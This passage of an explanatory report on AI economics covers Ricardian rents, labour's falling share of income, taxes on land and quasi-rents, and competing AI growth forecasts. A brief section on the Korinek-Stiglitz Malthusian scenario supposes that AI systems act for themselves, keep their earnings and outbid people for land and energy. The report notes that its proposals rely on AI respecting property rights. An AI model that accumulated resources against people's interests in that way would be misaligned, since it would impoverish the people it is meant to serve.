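where ε is the elasticity of substitution between people and machines, and v is land's share. If land earns 5 percent of income, wages rise as long as ε is below 20, so human work needs to be only slightly different. If land earned half of all income, ε would have to be below 2. Perfect substitutes have an infinite ε, so in that case wages fall however small land's share is.

### What income shares show now

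Ricardo's theory of how landlords, workers and capitalists divide output can be used to test which input is scarce. Four data series would show whether one of the candidate inputs had become binding.

| Series | Sign of a lasting shortage | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Land and natural-resource rents | A growing share of income | About 3 percent of world income, with no trend since 1970 |
| Profit margins on AI chips | High margins after production has stopped growing | 74.8 percent at Nvidia, while production grows fast |
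| Electricity prices | Prices that stay high after companies have had time to build power stations | Wholesale prices up 76 percent in a year in part of the United States, but no long-run rise in average retail prices |
| Labour's share of income | A rise, if work that only people can do is holding back output | 52.7 percent of American business output, the lowest since 1947 |

The labour figure, for the third quarter of 2026, comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and leaves out farms and government. A broader measure is consistent with it. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of American income.

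Economists would expect labour's share of income to fall if machines were replacing people faster than human work was becoming a bottleneck. But a falling share is weak evidence that AI is responsible, because companies can also gain at workers' expense through market power or weaker unions. Growth has not risen sharply either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour has risen 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 2.2 percent since 1947. Over the latest year it rose 2.4 percent, while hourly pay after inflation rose 0.7 percent. Trammell and Korinek (2025) found that any rise in capital's share was modest and that other causes could easily explain it.

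Some of the income that workers no longer receive may be going to the owners of chips and the companies that design them. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the quarter to October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Over a year, that would equal almost 1 percent of American GDP, although much of it comes from sales abroad. Most of Nvidia's profit is probably a quasi-rent or a return on its designs.

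The test could miss a real shortage. If the elasticity of substitution is one, land's share stays at 5 percent even as rents rise 79-fold, so the test has to track rents as well as shares. The 3 percent figure for natural resources also excludes urban land, where competition for places to live would show up. Today's shares are also a poor guide to which input would be scarce after full automation.

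### The return of Malthus

Korinek and Stiglitz end with a more speculative scenario, in which AI systems and people compete for the same resources. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so each AI system costs less to make and run than the last, while raising a child still takes about as much food and space as it ever did.

At first people gain, because AI produces a great deal and mostly uses materials, such as silicon, that people have little use for. But AI systems multiply until the last copy earns only its running cost, and a person doing the same work can earn no more than that.

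The copies also need land and energy, and they push up the price of both. Solar panels on the farmland that feeds an average person could supply more than 200 kilowatts, enough for over 2,000 robots using 100 watts each. A landowner would rent the field to whoever paid more, just as Ricardo's farmer gave the men's food to horses. This competition would hardly begin while deserts and other unused land remained available. Korinek and Stiglitz think populations might shrink even without starvation, because families could not afford children along with the space and education they wanted for them.

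The scenario requires machines that can do everything people do at lower cost, and land or energy that other inputs cannot easily replace. The machines must also multiply faster than new technology relieves the shortages. Korinek and Stiglitz also assume that people do not or cannot own the AI systems, which act for themselves and keep what they earn. That is the most doubtful assumption for systems like today's, which companies own. If people owned the machines, wages would still fall to the cost of running a machine, but the machines' earnings would go to their owners. Inequality among people would be extreme, but not everyone would be poor.

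People who own land or capital could grow richer as wages fell. With an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times as many machines, a household that used to earn $60,000 from work and $3,000 from renting out land would earn about $1,700 from work and about $850,000 from the land. A household with the same jobs but no land would have only the $1,700, and a tenant who had paid $3,000 for a similar plot would now owe about $850,000. With an elasticity of one, wages would be about $48,000 and the rent about $238,000, so the tenant still could not afford the plot.

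This reply to the Malthusian scenario is correct, since total income is much higher than before in both cases. But it doesn't help people who start without assets, and people who own assets might not keep them. Korinek and Stiglitz expect many owners to be tempted to sell, because AI systems could outbid other people for land and might be more willing to wait for a return. They suggest limiting such sales and giving everyone either permanent rights to a certain amount of energy or an income that rises with the price of scarce resources. Both the reply and these proposals depend on AI systems respecting property rights.

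### Taxing rent

Korinek and Stiglitz's last result is that machine labour could leave everyone better off if governments taxed the rent on scarce inputs and gave the money to those who would otherwise lose. Most taxes discourage people from producing what is taxed, but a landowner cannot produce less land. In the corn example with five grades of land, the best grade yields 40 units more than the worst, and the owner collects all 40 in rent. If the government takes 30, the owner still prefers the remaining 10 to leaving the land idle. The owner cannot pass the tax on either, because a tenant asked for more than 40 would do better on the worst land. Land also cannot move abroad, as Ricardo feared capital would.

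A tax on machines would be more harmful. Suppose machines produce output equal to their own value each year, people save 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out. The AK model then gives growth of 20 percent a year. If the government took a fifth of all output and people consumed the proceeds, growth would fall to 15 percent, and after 20 years the economy would be less than half as large as it would have been.

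The revenue from a tax on rent would grow as wages fell. With 100 times as many machines and an elasticity of one, land's 5 percent share would be worth four times today's total income. With ten times as many, it would be worth about 45 percent of today's income, slightly less than workers earn now. The tax has to fall on land alone, because people would build fewer buildings and drains if those were taxed too.

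The case for taxing quasi-rents is weaker, because the prospect of high profits leads companies to increase supply. A tax on the profits of existing chip factories would not make those factories disappear, but companies would expect the government to tax new factories too. They would build fewer, and the shortage would last longer. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge this difficulty. In their view, a tax on unexpected gains from existing capital does no harm, provided the government can tell existing capital from new.

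It is just as hard to tell how much of an inventor's profit is excessive. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 billion on risky research, and one of them earns $10 billion while the others earn nothing. The winner's $9 billion profit looks like a rent, but the ten companies together have only broken even. If the government took half of that profit and gave the losers no relief, the average company would lose $450 million, and fewer companies would try next time.

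Korinek and Stiglitz think very large fortunes can be taxed without much effect on work or investment. They doubt, for example, that Bill Gates would have worked or invested much less if the government had promised in advance to take half of everything he earned above $10 billion. They also suggest stronger competition law and shorter patents, which would reduce excess profits by making it easier for rivals to enter the market.

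*Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a commentary on a website that favours land taxes, accepts that the argument is much stronger for land than for AI companies. Assessors have established methods for valuing land separately from the buildings on it, but nobody has a reliable way to separate an AI company's rent from the return on its inventions.

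## Why do growth forecasts for AI differ so widely?

Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from less than a tenth of a percentage point to about 30 points. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about how much work AI will take over and how soon. Diminishing returns matter more for forecasts that run to 2100, where the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The economic data for 2026 fit almost every forecast, because AI still does only a small part of the economy's work.

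### Who predicts what

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), collects forecasts published since 2023. The table gives a selection, along with three predictions by technologists that Moll and Imas quote.

| Forecaster | Place and period | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu, economist | United States, ten years | 0.07 points a year added to productivity growth |
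| Penn Wharton Budget Model | United States, to 2035 | 0.15 points a year added |
| International Monetary Fund staff | Europe, five years | 0.2 points a year added |
| OECD | United States, ten years | 0.25 to 0.6 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Goldman Sachs | United States, ten years after widespread adoption | 1.5 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | No date quoted | Growth of 10 to 15 percent a year |
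| Leopold Aschenbrenner, former OpenAI researcher | The decade ahead | Growth of 30 percent a year or more |
| GATE, a model by Epoch AI | World, by 2035 | Growth of 30 percent a year |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | The 2030s | "Economic doublings" |

Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 percent a year, although two doublings in a decade would need only 15 percent. The forecasts also differ partly because the forecasters answered different questions. The figures at the top are averages over five or ten years, while GATE's 30 percent is the growth rate reached once AI does a large share of all work.

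Acemoglu multiplies four figures to estimate that AI would raise American productivity by 0.71 percent in ten years. AI could affect about 20 percent of the tasks in the economy, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour is somewhat more than half of the total cost. The estimate is small because so few tasks are automated, and diminishing returns play no part in the calculation.

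Some people who work in AI expect growth below 10 percent a year. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2 percent in official and private forecasts. The experts expected about 4 percent if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave such rapid progress a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

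### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, uses a single model of the American economy to produce very different forecasts for three scenarios. It assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with or by AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
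| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Acemoglu's method gives nearly the same answers as the full model. It multiplies the share of work by the gain (taken as a logarithm) and by labour's 60 percent share of income. This gives productivity increases of 0.7, 3.2 and 14 percent, compared with 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent in the full model. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns attract investment. Forecasts from economists who use this method can still differ 20-fold because they start from different guesses about what AI will do by 2030.

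Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, so people keep all the physical work, which would eventually cause diminishing returns. Cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of American workers. If AI did all of that work in unlimited amounts and the displaced workers moved to other jobs, output could rise to at most about seven times its starting level, according to the formula 1/(1−b)² for automated tasks. At 15 percent growth a year, output would take about 14 years to reach that ceiling, so the ceiling hardly affects a forecast for 2030.

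Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public guide to the model, describes criticisms from economists who read a draft. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### Why Moll and Imas expect slower growth

Moll and Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively and that standard theory allows explosive economic growth. They suggest a baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth a year for the next 10 to 15 years, but stress that this is not a forecast. They advise asking first how rich people will be, and then what growth rate that implies.

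| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,600 times |

Doubling income in 15 years would be remarkable, but it requires average growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth would take time to speed up, so if it rose steadily from 2 percent, it would have to reach about 7.5 percent in the last year.

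This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on intuition about what is plausible. The same intuition might have ruled out China's growth of about 10 percent a year, which quadruples output in 15 years.

Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People go on spending heavily on what machines produce, rather than on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
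- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI do not destroy a great deal of economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology then advances explosively.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five were true. But they are not independent, since AI that could do most jobs could probably do most research too. The last assumption may also be unnecessary, because in the AK model sufficiently productive machines produce explosive growth without technical progress. Binder's doubling times of about a year are based on 2017 technology.

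Moll has also bet on slower growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and Andrew Ho agreed in August with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises within a year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. Because the comparison is with the peak, a rebound from a recession does not count.

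MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so its members would expect to gain if they thought the chance of such growth was above 20 percent. Both sides could therefore consider such growth unlikely. Moll could also win the bet but be wrong about the next 15 years, for example if growth reached 12 percent in 2036.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that steady growth is a recent exception. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Davidson attributes this acceleration to a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Population growth kept most people poor, as Malthus said, but it also sped up invention.

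Until around 1880, higher output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Davidson adds that many models built to explain modern growth also predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. A further argument, which doesn't depend on a model, is that growth has accelerated greatly before, and about 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

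The historical trend cannot serve as a forecast by itself, because a simple curve that fits it well reaches infinite output in 2047 and the figures for early centuries are rough. By contrast, a graph reproduced by Conversable Economist shows that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Davidson gives this newer and better evidence more weight for the near future and the longer record more weight for the distant future.

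Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too, because slower population growth would mean fewer new researchers. Most economists were more doubtful about explosive growth. In the best survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent up to 2100. But the survey contained no mention of AI and no questions about extreme outcomes.

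In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined nine objections and found none of them decisive. They took regulation and shortages of inputs such as land and energy seriously, but complained that critics rarely calculate how much a shortage would slow growth. Their own calculation, with constant technology, gives growth above 30 percent a year if

c < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

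Here c is the cost of the computing hardware that does one worker's job, and s is the share of output that people save. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at about $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. At $30,000 the required rate would be 32 percent, and at $150,000 people would have to save everything they produced. The estimate of c depends on a very uncertain figure for the brain's computing power, and it leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

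Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds to widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. The Foundation for American Innovation calls their paper and Davidson's report useful thought experiments with limited methods. The authors themselves warn that they apply growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

Erdil, Besiroglu and others later built GATE, a model that links spending on computing to automation and growth. It predicts that growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of useful tasks. Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying he does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the developers call the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They have added optional settings that slow growth, including one that makes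 investors uncertain whether AI will pay off.

### What the two sides disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, while Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds cover the whole century, so both pairs could be right. If automation makes the economy ten times as large over 15 years, growth averages 16.6 percent a year, but if it takes 50 years, the average is 4.7 percent. Two people who agree about diminishing returns and what AI will eventually be able to do could still differ as much as Moll and the AI companies, because they expect it to happen at different speeds.

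If some essential work always needs people, automation will never be complete, and adding machines will eventually bring diminishing returns. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, identifies disagreement about these weak links as the main division between the two groups. Coey notes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and doubts that it will change the minds of optimists, who are optimistic because AI might soon do the tasks that past automation left to people.

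The dispute over how easily other inputs can replace scarce ones is also about diminishing returns, but it matters less over a few years. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks in Epoch AI's GATE model is about 0.6, and Epoch AI found that even much lower values usually still allow a large acceleration in the first five simulated years. The elasticity for land also makes little difference until other inputs have grown several-fold.

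Forecasters also disagree about diminishing returns in research. Davidson expects AI to speed up invention, but in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of ideas by 2030 because physical tasks still slow research. They say this figure is probably a lower bound.

Forecasts of AI investment differ widely. GATE calculates that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025 alone. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion for the eight years from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of American GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the railway, highway and telecommunications booms, but the annual average is only about a twentieth of GATE's figure for 2025. Diminishing returns explain little of this gap. GATE assumes a planner who knows that AI will pay off, while real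 investors face uncertainty and may not capture all the benefits of their investments.

The results of Korinek and colleagues also depend on the supply of capital. In their extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 21 percent if investment responds weakly to higher returns and by 43 percent if it responds without limit.

### Would anyone buy the output?

Most of these models assume that someone will buy whatever the economy can produce. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) criticises the Anthropic model for this, because people who lose their jobs spend less, which can put other people out of work. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission.

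In their extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would be without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra output, equal to about 32 percent of GDP without AI. If the owners spend 40 percent of this on consumption, the remaining 60 percent, or about 19 percent of GDP without AI, has to go into investment, exports or government spending. Otherwise, firms cannot sell everything they can make, and they cut production.

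Explosive growth requires this kind of heavy saving, but firms must also turn the savings into new machines. The demand objection is therefore strongest when automation makes owners richer but gives them few profitable things to build. Lower interest rates would encourage investment, and governments could give money to people who would spend it. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI.

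AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* objects that growth of 30 percent a year would mean massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. People can only eat so much, but output can also grow through investment and new products. The objection is about limited demand rather than diminishing returns in production, since the machines could make more if anyone wanted it.

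### What the economy shows so far

Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because companies import most of the equipment, and imports do not count as American output. Including the stock market boom, which makes shareholders spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Both figures measure the effect of extra spending on the level of GDP, not on its yearly growth. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

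Federal Reserve economists cited in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) estimated that AI investment contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annualised growth in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts. This estimate is compatible with Furman's smaller number, because 0.73 points at an annual rate raises the level of GDP by only about 0.2 percent in a quarter.

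*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (Feng, 2026) reports Furman's calculation that American output per hour has grown an average of 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, and slightly faster recently. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

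Furman thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, and he expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. But the economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026.

We cannot yet tell from these figures which forecast is right, because all three scenarios imply a similarly small effect today and diverge mainly after 2027. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with 14 percent of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4 percent of all work. With gains of 35 to 57 percent on those tasks, Acemoglu's method gives a productivity increase of only about 0.25 to 0.4 percent.

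Weak productivity can also precede large gains. Furman told Feng that some firms have become less productive because their staff spend time learning to use AI, that most firms have not seriously adopted it, and that perhaps a tenth have worked out how to benefit. This explanation will become less convincing if the other nine tenths do not catch up. By 2030, it will be clear whether growth is closer to 2.4 percent or 15 percent.

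### When cheap goods disappear from GDP

Great technical progress can have little effect on GDP. In a review of Davidson's report quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, the economist Benjamin Jones gives the example of an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Farming has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because its products became so cheap.

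GDP correctly records only a small gain from better corn harvesters. People can eat only so much corn, so better harvesters are now worth only the few workers and machines they free for other uses. This is another example of the cost disease, which could slow growth in the same way if AI made many services almost free.

In other cases GDP misses real gains. Suppose a million people each stop paying $500 for professional advice and get equally good advice from an AI system for $20. The professionals find other work and produce $480 million of other goods and services. If statisticians treat the AI's advice as the same service at a lower price, they record growth of $480 million. If they treat it as a different product, they subtract $500 million of lost advice and add $20 million of AI services, which offsets the professionals' new output, so they record no growth. GDP also leaves out most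 of what people do for themselves at home with AI's help.

The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP may overstate AI's immediate contribution by counting the huge spending on equipment, and understate the wider gains in productivity. Companies also record much of the cost of training models as an ordinary expense rather than as investment, so it does not appear in GDP as new capital. If this undercounting grew, AI could improve people's lives far more than the official figures showed, and MacAskill's side could still lose the bet, which depends on those figures.
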